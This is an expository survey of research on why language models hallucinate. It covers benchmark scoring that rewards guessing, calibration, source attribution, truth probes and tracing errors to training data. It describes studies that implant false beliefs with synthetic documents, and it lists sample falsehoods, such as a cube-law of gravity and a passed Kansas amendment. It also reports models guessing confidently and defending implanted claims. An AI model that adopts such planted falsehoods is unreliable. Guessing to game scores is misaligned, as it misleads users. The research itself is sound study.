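*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows how a model can also produce false statements without having learned any. Kalai and colleagues connect writing true statements to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

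Take all the plausible statements on some subject. A language model gives each one a probability, so it can double as a classifier. If there are E false statements, the classifier labels a statement true when its probability is above 1/E and false otherwise. The test for this classifier consists half of true statements from the corpus and half of false ones chosen at random. For V true statements, the theorem says

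share of output that is false ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

For example, a birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it labels them all false. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 1/2. The theorem's lower bound on the share of false answers is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses evenly among the dates is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

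The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes true and false statements. Each false statement above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. True statements below the threshold lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model must give everything below the threshold about the same total probability as the corpus does. The true statements there are too few and too improbable to account for that total, so false ones make up most of it.

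The most frequently quoted result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The count of facts that appear once is used to estimate how much is missing from the corpus, not to identify which birthdays the model gets wrong. Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By a method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement would be about someone whose birthday is not yet in the corpus. A calibrated model still answers questions about such people as often as the corpus would, and its answers are nearly always wrong.

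The full formula also subtracts a correction for sample size. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model and a share of 20%, this bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about the share seen once, so the bound is close to the best possible. They say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely confirm the relationship.

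### What the theorem assumes

The birthday result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the corpus. It is of little use for facts that are widely repeated. Nearly every country's capital appears many times, so the share seen only once is close to zero, and the formula does not imply that the model must make errors.

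It also leaves out learned falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues assume a corpus without errors and expect real corpora to make matters worse. The older version of the theory, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), defines truth only by the source of the documents. As Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this theory only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia, so a model that repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes would count as accurate.

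Das and Srivastava also proved that giving up calibration isn't enough for a model to avoid hallucination. In their setting, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and adding more data doesn't change this. But they assume, like Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to multiply can correctly answer multiplication problems it has never seen.

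Hallucination can still be avoided in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. It would be badly calibrated to ordinary text, because people rarely write "I don't know" in place of a date.

A wrong answer alone doesn't prove a fault in the training data. Birthdays missing from the corpus lead to errors even if every document is true. Other errors come from the model's design. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also often invent references to books and articles. These errors are harder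 to explain, because most publications appear in several places and few should be missing from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Tests with no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it has no information, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other, WildBench, gave a little. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined.

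They propose telling the model how the test penalises errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining costs nothing, a model with probability p of being right should answer when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

With a penalty of 3 points, for example, t is 0.75. A model that follows this rule will stop guessing birthdays. It will still give 1913 for the bridge, because it assigns that date a probability of 0.8, which makes the expected score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The date is wrong, so the model loses 3 points. A penalty changes how much confidence the model needs before it answers, but it doesn't change which claims the model is confident about.

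*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the incentive matters. It reports that moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Besides benchmarks, the language models that developers use as graders may also contribute to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says these graders tend to favour long answers and often miss subtle errors in fluent ones.

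One objection in *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concerns grading mistakes of this sort. Its author worries that Kalai and colleagues consider what the model doesn't know but overlook what the grader doesn't know. The author also asks why, if benchmarks reward guessing, the best models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. In the post's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both recognised that they didn't know Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek's model still invented three dates, but it declined to answer when the prompt explicitly offered that option. The post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, and a few trials on one famous example prove little, especially since developers may have seen the example too. The question is still a good one, and benchmark scoring can't be the only influence on how often models guess.

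*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related complaint that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but never separate the two in an experiment to measure how much each contributes. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows roughly as little in both cases, but an honest reply would differ.

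*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the proposal to change the tests. It argues that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer, so it can only learn to imitate the wording of a refusal. This claim is too strong for guesses, because the agreement check uses only the model's own outputs and removed most of the errors for three of four models. In the 2026 experiments, models also declined more often when the stated threshold was higher. The argument is stronger for learned falsehoods, where the model's outputs may look the same as they would for a true fact.

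### Confidence before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as an early demonstration that a model's replies to questions and its internal activations both help predict whether its answers are right. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities were close to its actual success rates, but the match was looser after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues expect this because only pretraining directly rewards the model for matching the corpus.

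In a 2026 experiment, they told the same four models that declining a question would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, or 90% in another condition. Answering would therefore raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above that percentage. All four models scored lower than if they had declined every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right in the first condition, and fewer than 90% in the second. A well-calibrated model following the instructions would have been right more often than that in both conditions.

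The models might have been overconfident, or they might have followed the instructions badly, and the scores don't show which. The questions were also obscure trivia, so the result may not apply to everyday questions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the confidence of finished models, even on questions where the corpus contains no mistake.

Developers can correct average overconfidence by scaling every probability down, say from 0.95 to 0.75. This brings the model's average confidence closer to its actual accuracy. But if a true claim and a false one both started at 0.95, they both end at 0.75, and the user still can't tell them apart. Signals inside the network might distinguish them, which experiments with probes and implanted facts could test.

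### No record of the source

A person who remembers that a bridge opened in 1913 may also remember reading it on an unreliable website. A language model normally has no such record of where it learned a claim, because training adds up the small changes from every document in the same weights. The weights may well contain traces of the original documents, but they don't contain a list that links each claim to its source.

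This is why the model can't discount the 80 copies of the misprint. Someone who knew that all 80 came from one website would count them as a single source, and might prefer the 20 documents that have 1931. Training leaves the model with only the combined effect of the 100 documents. If a user asks for a source, the model predicts what a citation would look like, and that citation may be false even when the answer is right.

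Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to add the missing record in two stages:

1. They gave each document a unique identifier and trained the model to associate it with the facts in that document.
2. They fine-tuned the model to give the identifier of a supporting document along with its answer.

The model learned to cite its training documents faithfully, and its perplexity barely worsened. But the documents were synthetic, and the method depended on data augmentation, presenting the same material in several altered forms during pretraining.

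Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used more realistic data, drawn from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a collection of scientific papers, along with new documents the model couldn't have seen before. They trained existing models further to link a source to its facts and a fact to its source, which is the direction a user needs. They also found that combining these citations with citations from a search made models more robust when the search returned irrelevant material.

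Both methods work only for documents that had identifiers during training, so they can't recover the sources of what a model learned earlier. The model also predicts the citation, so the citation can be wrong. Even a correct citation shows only where a claim came from. If the model answers 1913 and correctly names a page with the misprint, the year is still wrong. The user can at least open that page and look for its evidence, which they can't do with only a probability of 0.8.

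### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy said that it was November 2025, the model replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, but it called them fabrications and listed supposed signs that an AI had made them.

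Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 looked up the headlines and accepted the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reply: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now." Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the same outline. All three reports rely on Karpathy's account of one conversation, so they don't show how often this happened.

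Users had reported the same error in the previous model, however, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on Google's ordinary chat site but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Another explained that the chat site gives the model tools, such as search, for finding the date. A third had played along with the mistake until the model's replies treated his messages as coming from the future.

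A corpus that ends in 2024 has little to suggest a later year, so the model could learn the wrong date even from accurate documents. It could have inferred that people would use it after its training ended, but its confidence about the date gave no sign that the date needed checking. That confidence also led the model to discount contrary evidence, because a news article from 2025 looks like a forgery if the year is almost certainly 2024.

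Karpathy's screenshots and the search results were both part of the model's prompt. Post-training may have taught it to rely on the output of its own tools more than on a user's claims, but nobody seems to have tested this. The date was also unusually easy to check, because almost any current news page gives it. A search about the bridge would probably return some of the 80 pages with the misprint, so a newspaper from 1931 would be a better source.

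## Does anything inside the model mark a learned falsehood as false?

A model that has learned a misprinted date gives it as confidently as a correct one and has no record of the source of the misprint. But an answer reveals only a small part of what happens in the network, and the calculation behind a false answer might still differ from the one behind a true answer.

A model could represent learned falsehoods differently from truths without anyone knowing how to find the difference. Researchers who can find it can use it to check the model. The model might also use it to lower its confidence in a false claim or correct it. Experiments have found traces of false training that researchers can often detect, but models seldom use them. Some plausible falsehoods seem to leave no sign that they are false.

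### How a truth probe works

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)))

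Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's own weights and b is a constant.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on statements that are clearly true or false and records the activations at the end of each one. One simple method sets the probe's weights to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the first averaged 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, while the second averaged 1 for both. The weights would be 2 and 0, so the probe would ignore the second activation and label a statement true if the first was high enough.

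The researcher then tests the probe on other subjects. If a probe trained on Spanish translations also separates true from false statements about cities, it probably detects something general. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

### Where a truth signal could come from

Training to predict the next token never requires a model to label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest that such a direction helps with prediction because false statements tend to appear together (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025). A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability.

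They looked for this pattern in news articles where annotators had labelled mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were false. If these had been scattered at random, both mentions would have been false in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is weak evidence about misinformation, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, an accurate report that a vote did not take place would also count as false.

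Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences of four tokens, equivalent to "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The first attribute was therefore a clue to whether the second would be correct. If a share ρ of the sequences are true and there are very many possible attributes, using this clue lowers the average loss on the last token by

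−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half of the sequences are true and 0.056 when 99% are.

The trained model detects the clue by comparing the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. For "France", the layer adds the predicted attribute, Paris, and subtracts France. For "Paris", it adds the matching subject, France, and subtracts Paris, so the four contributions cancel out. If the text has "Rome" instead, the layer adds Italy and subtracts Rome, and nothing cancels. If each contribution has size 1, the squared length of this part of the activations is 0 for the true statement and 4 for the false one.

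A standard step called layer normalisation then divides the activations by their total length. This length is smaller after a true statement, so dividing by it leaves a stronger prediction of the next attribute. The same step also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500.

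In this artificial world, a subject's true attribute is the one that most often appears with it. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth directions in larger models as agreement with the majority of the training examples. If most documents repeat a misprinted date, a signal of this kind would probably mark the correct date as false, because nothing in the mechanism favours the rarer date. Their experiment didn't test this, since its errors were random.

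### Twenty-four false facts

To test whether a model marks learned falsehoods as false, researchers need falsehoods they know it has learned. They usually teach it these by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used this method for the 450 °F cake experiment and for 23 other false facts, which they sorted by how plausible each would seem to the model.

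| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before the data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical claims | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Claims against basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) |

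For each fact, Slocum and colleagues prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model then wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each fact on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens) mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

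The researchers compared this with two methods that take less computation. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of the false fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used a program called AlphaEdit to change the weights that link a subject to a particular attribute.

Direct editing mostly failed to make the models use the false facts in related tasks. Prompting and document training succeeded, except with many of the least plausible claims. One model trained on the false law of gravity used it to estimate how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Using a claim in related tasks doesn't show how firmly the model has learned it, since a prompt can produce the same behaviour.

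The number and variety of documents both mattered. Models usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 but generated the documents from fewer different instructions, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it less in indirect tasks. For one of the least plausible claims, about a supposed habit of programmers, the rate of false answers fell from 80% to 50% when models trained on 2,000 documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 different ones. The rate did not fall for more plausible claims.

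The original model's probabilities also helped predict the outcome. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and this explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

### Challenging the model

Prompted models and models trained on documents responded very differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents hardly changed their answers, while prompted models often went back to the true answer.

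For example, in August 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, with 59% against. One model had trained on documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, it still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had rejected it.

In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact for four turns. The trained models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented documents. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model eventually admitted that its account had problems, while the trained model defended the result to the end. But Claude attacked only the logic of the story, and an opponent who cited the real vote count could have made a stronger case.

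Outside evidence was much more effective. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the trained models' belief in the false facts fell substantially. But the original model accepted most kinds of false fact at a comparable rate when a search returned a detailed false account. The models were probably following the search results in both cases, so the correction doesn't show that the trained models had retained the truth internally.

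Learned claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it, so the correct law was evidently still in the weights. Models also became much less likely to choose the false version of claims of this kind when they could compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

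Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the trained models might only be pretending to believe the false facts. They instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, then asked it and the trained model questions where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the trained one.

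### More time to think

Reasoning at length before answering might help a model detect that a false claim conflicts with other things it has learned. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing. They told it to think critically, question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions, and they lengthened its reasoning in four ways.

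None of them consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice for baking a cake and still chose 450 °F. Models switched between the true and false answers during their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for the least plausible false claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones.

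The model reasoned usefully for at most about 1,200 tokens, then mostly repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little practice at questioning what they firmly believe, so a model with such practice might do better. In tests of models from several families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

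### Warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice listed the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but made little or no difference to belief in more plausible ones.

The models could easily recognise such documents as false when asked directly. During training, they either did not use this ability or learned the claims despite using it. The second possibility would be unsurprising, because the loss is lower when a model predicts the next token correctly, even if the page begins with a warning.

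In one method that did prevent belief, the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. Slocum and colleagues think this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Such a model could give a false answer while representing it as false, and Sutradhar and Roger cite earlier work in which linear probes detected this in models.

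The apparent credibility of the documents mattered less than their consistency. Belief stayed about the same whether the documents quoted famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. It rose substantially when the researchers revised poor documents to match the description of the false world more closely and state the claim more directly. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

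Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable sources doesn't contradict this. Their model could learn from earlier examples which label went with correct definitions, whereas no earlier examples showed whether a famous name in an invented article went with correct information.

### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about what category real things belong to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one true and one matching the implanted fact. The probe usually labelled the implanted statement true and the true one false, except for the least plausible claims.

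It did the same for prompted models, whose answers did not survive being challenged. A standard truth probe therefore seems to show what a model is treating as true at the time, not how firmly it holds the claim. Someone using one to look for learned falsehoods would miss most of the plausible ones.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any linear probe that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and also used 20 ordinary facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the false ones labelled as false, then tested it on statements about the remaining one. Including the implanted true facts stopped a probe from succeeding just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

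These probes detected most of the false facts, although the standard probe had classified many similar ones as true. But they missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five false events before it. No single direction separated these missed falsehoods from true statements across subjects, though a more complex classifier might still find a difference. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes detected more of the false events before the cutoff, so synthetic documents leave traces unrelated to truth.

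The successful probes may also have relied partly on such traces. Slocum and colleagues broke one probe down into simpler features. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe could have been detecting their tone. A probe that identifies false facts this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves them.

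### Words for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a more specific sign of disbelief using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a middle layer's activations would affect the model's final choice of words, and uses that estimate to translate them into a ranked list of tokens. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were English or Chinese words for falsehood, such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

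The table gives the average count across the middle layers of Qwen3-8B just after the model processed a fact in a labelled part of its prompt. The last two rows are for the model that Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned to accept whatever fact appeared in that part.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about this false fact | False | 0.006 |
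| Trained on documents about another false fact | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | False | 0.013 |

The original model had an internal sign that the claims were false. Training on a claim removed this sign for that claim, and the lens reading became like the one for a true fact. This is good evidence that the trained model doesn't still represent the claim as false while answering as if it were true, at least not in words that the lens can detect.

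Training may also have weakened the signal more generally. Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in an ordinary system prompt without the label. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, while the models trained to accept facts in the prompt averaged 0.31 to 0.34. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same overall results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop.

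The falsity reading predicted differences between models better than differences between individual facts. After two rebuttals from a user, the original model still defended a false fact in the prompt 0.6% of the time, compared with 47% for the model trained to accept such facts. But the reading didn't predict which facts the trained model would give up. After reinforcement learning that discouraged the model from naming the prompt as its source, the reading predicted this moderately well, with a correlation of −0.37.

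### Effects on unrelated claims

Learning one falsehood might also blur the difference between true and false statements on other subjects. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this with a simple probe that subtracts one average from another. It describes training Llama-3 8B on three false claims and, for comparison, on three ordinary datasets. The probe then gave each of 40 plain true or false statements a probability of being true.

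| Training text | Documents or examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| A false discovery of a dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that varies by location | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
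| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the columns beside them because of rounding.)

The post concludes that false facts specifically make truth less separable. This is doubtful, because training on correct mathematics problems reduced the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false facts. Training on unusual text of any kind could have caused much of the effect. The number of documents also rose from one false claim to the next, so the post can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the amount of text. The gap did stay smaller when the probe was retrained on the altered model, so the truth direction hadn't simply moved.

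Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a false fact also made models more likely to rate invented things as real. When asked whether things were real or fictional, the original Qwen3-8B gave invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average was 0.343 for 25 models that had each trained on documents about one false fact. Their confidence in real things stayed about the same. Documents that confidently describe things that don't exist may therefore make a model more likely to treat other unfamiliar names as real, although the experiment didn't include models trained on documents about a true fact for comparison.

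### Reading the subject from outside

An outsider with copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning can often tell what the training was about without seeing the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. Twenty had been trained on false facts, and the others had learned things such as bad medical advice or a secret word for a guessing game.

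The method works as follows:

1. Both versions of the model process 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. A program subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averages the differences.
3. One tool translates the average difference into words. Another adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which pushes the model to write text like its training data.

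For a model trained on the false baking advice, the words included "culinary". The altered model answered an unrelated request with text about a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the comparison of activations, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It recovered precise details less often. Its descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 in 30% of cases with the comparison and 1% without it.

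The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Since every fine-tuning document was about baking, a model could lower its loss with a constant bias towards baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the models predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of web pages and original training data, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Mixing in web pages sometimes weakened the false belief as well, particularly in a small Llama model. The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

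The method reveals what material a model was trained on, but not whether that material was true. A model fine-tuned on correct baking advice would presumably favour the same culinary words. An auditor would still have to check what the model had learned about cakes against a cookbook.

The same limit applies to a model's reports about itself. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Before the researchers added ordinary web pages and other safeguards to the training, the models sometimes named the right subject. But they named it about as often when asked for *true* information from their recent training, so the training had made the subject prominent in the model without marking it as false.

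Models were more likely to reveal the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, probably because so many of the documents described the fact as surprising. That question would be less useful for finding a misprinted date, which is usually stated as an ordinary fact.

### How planted falsehoods differ from accidental ones

Researchers plant falsehoods so that they can compare a model before and after training and know exactly which claim to test. They rarely have either advantage with an accidental error. It may have entered the weights at any point in pretraining, mixed with text on many other subjects, so no earlier copy of the model differs only in that error. Minder and colleagues warn that models with narrow fine-tuning may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that learned something in broader training. A scanning error in pretraining should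 therefore be harder to find by their method than the baking advice was.

Most of the planted facts also had to replace something the model already knew. The original Llama had learned the result of the Kansas vote and the law of gravity, and some of that knowledge could survive. But a model might have known little or nothing about when an obscure bridge opened before it learned the wrong year. This makes the error most like the invented events after the cutoff, which the strictest probes failed to detect. Accidental errors about obscure subjects may therefore leave even less sign that they are false than most of the planted facts did, although no one has measured this directly.

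Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis also suggests that a model may not mark isolated mistakes as false. A model could learn to group conspiracy theories with other false claims because they usually appear together. But a misprint in a good reference work is surrounded by true statements, so nothing in the nearby text would help the model classify it as false.

Other differences make planted falsehoods seem more firmly held than accidental ones. Slocum and colleagues' documents explained the false claim's causes and consequences and almost never contradicted one another, whereas a misprint is often just one wrong number in a stock sentence. Documents with the correct version may also keep appearing throughout pretraining, but the synthetic documents came last, with no correct ones alongside them. How firmly a model defends the false Kansas result under questioning is therefore a poor guide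 to how it would defend an ordinary misprint.

A more direct test would train two models from scratch on the same large corpus, except that one realistic error would be corrected in the second model's copy. Researchers could vary how many documents repeated the error and whether any contradicted it, then probe and challenge both models. Krestnikov's experiments controlled the errors in this way, but he measured which answers the models preferred and did not examine their activations.

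## How do developers find and remove a learned falsehood?

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so it can publicly explain how it traced one model's false answer to its source. OLMo 2 13B told users that its knowledge ended in August 2023, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022, according to Ai2's *Going beyond open data*. The researchers found the wrong date in post-training examples and removed text containing knowledge cutoff dates from the post-training data of a larger model, OLMo 2 32B.

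Most investigations need more steps than this, because a developer who sees a false answer doesn't yet know whether the error is in the weights.

### Ruling out other causes

A developer can narrow down the cause of an answer like "August 2023" by changing one thing at a time:

1. Read the whole prompt that the software sent to the model. SmolLM3's chat template includes a knowledge cutoff date, for example, so a template copied from another model could supply the wrong one.
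2. Switch off web search, start a new conversation and ask again. If the error disappears, it probably came from a fetched page or an earlier message.
3. Ask several times in different wordings, including questions that depend on the claim without asking for it, such as whether the model would know about an election held in May 2023. Answers that vary widely suggest a guess. An error that appears with only one wording may be a misapplied habit, like Claude Haiku's rejection of 5+8=13.
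4. Run the same weights with the same prompt in different software, always picking the most probable token. If the answers clearly differ, one of the two programs probably has a fault.

An error that remains after all four checks is probably in the weights, although a model can also make the same guess every time. Saved copies from earlier in training can show when the error first appeared. If OLMo's pretrained model didn't give August 2023 but the fine-tuned one did, a developer could start by searching the post-training data, which has fewer than 2 million documents, instead of all 3 billion.

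### Searching for the same words

Ai2 found the source with OLMoTrace, a program that looks for passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. It searches everything the model trained on, which for OLMo 2 32B is 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

Reading that much text for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index treats each position in the corpus as the start of a string and sorts the positions alphabetically by those strings. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, the entries just before and after where it would appear show how much of its beginning the corpus does contain.

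The search has five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage that also occurs in the corpus. It ignores passages that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, so long passages with rare words score best.
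3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that favours documents sharing distinctive words with the question and answer.

The first three steps take most of the computing time. They averaged 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the claim from documents that word it differently. A developer who searches for "the bridge opened in 1913" will miss a page that says it opened the year before the First World War.

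*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with computer code. After the researchers renamed a program's variables, OLMoTrace could still trace extracts of 7 tokens. With extracts longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because every new name interrupted the match. The researchers had developed a rival method, but their explanation follows from how exact matching works.

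### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove it, retrain the model and ask again. Nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which use gradients:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

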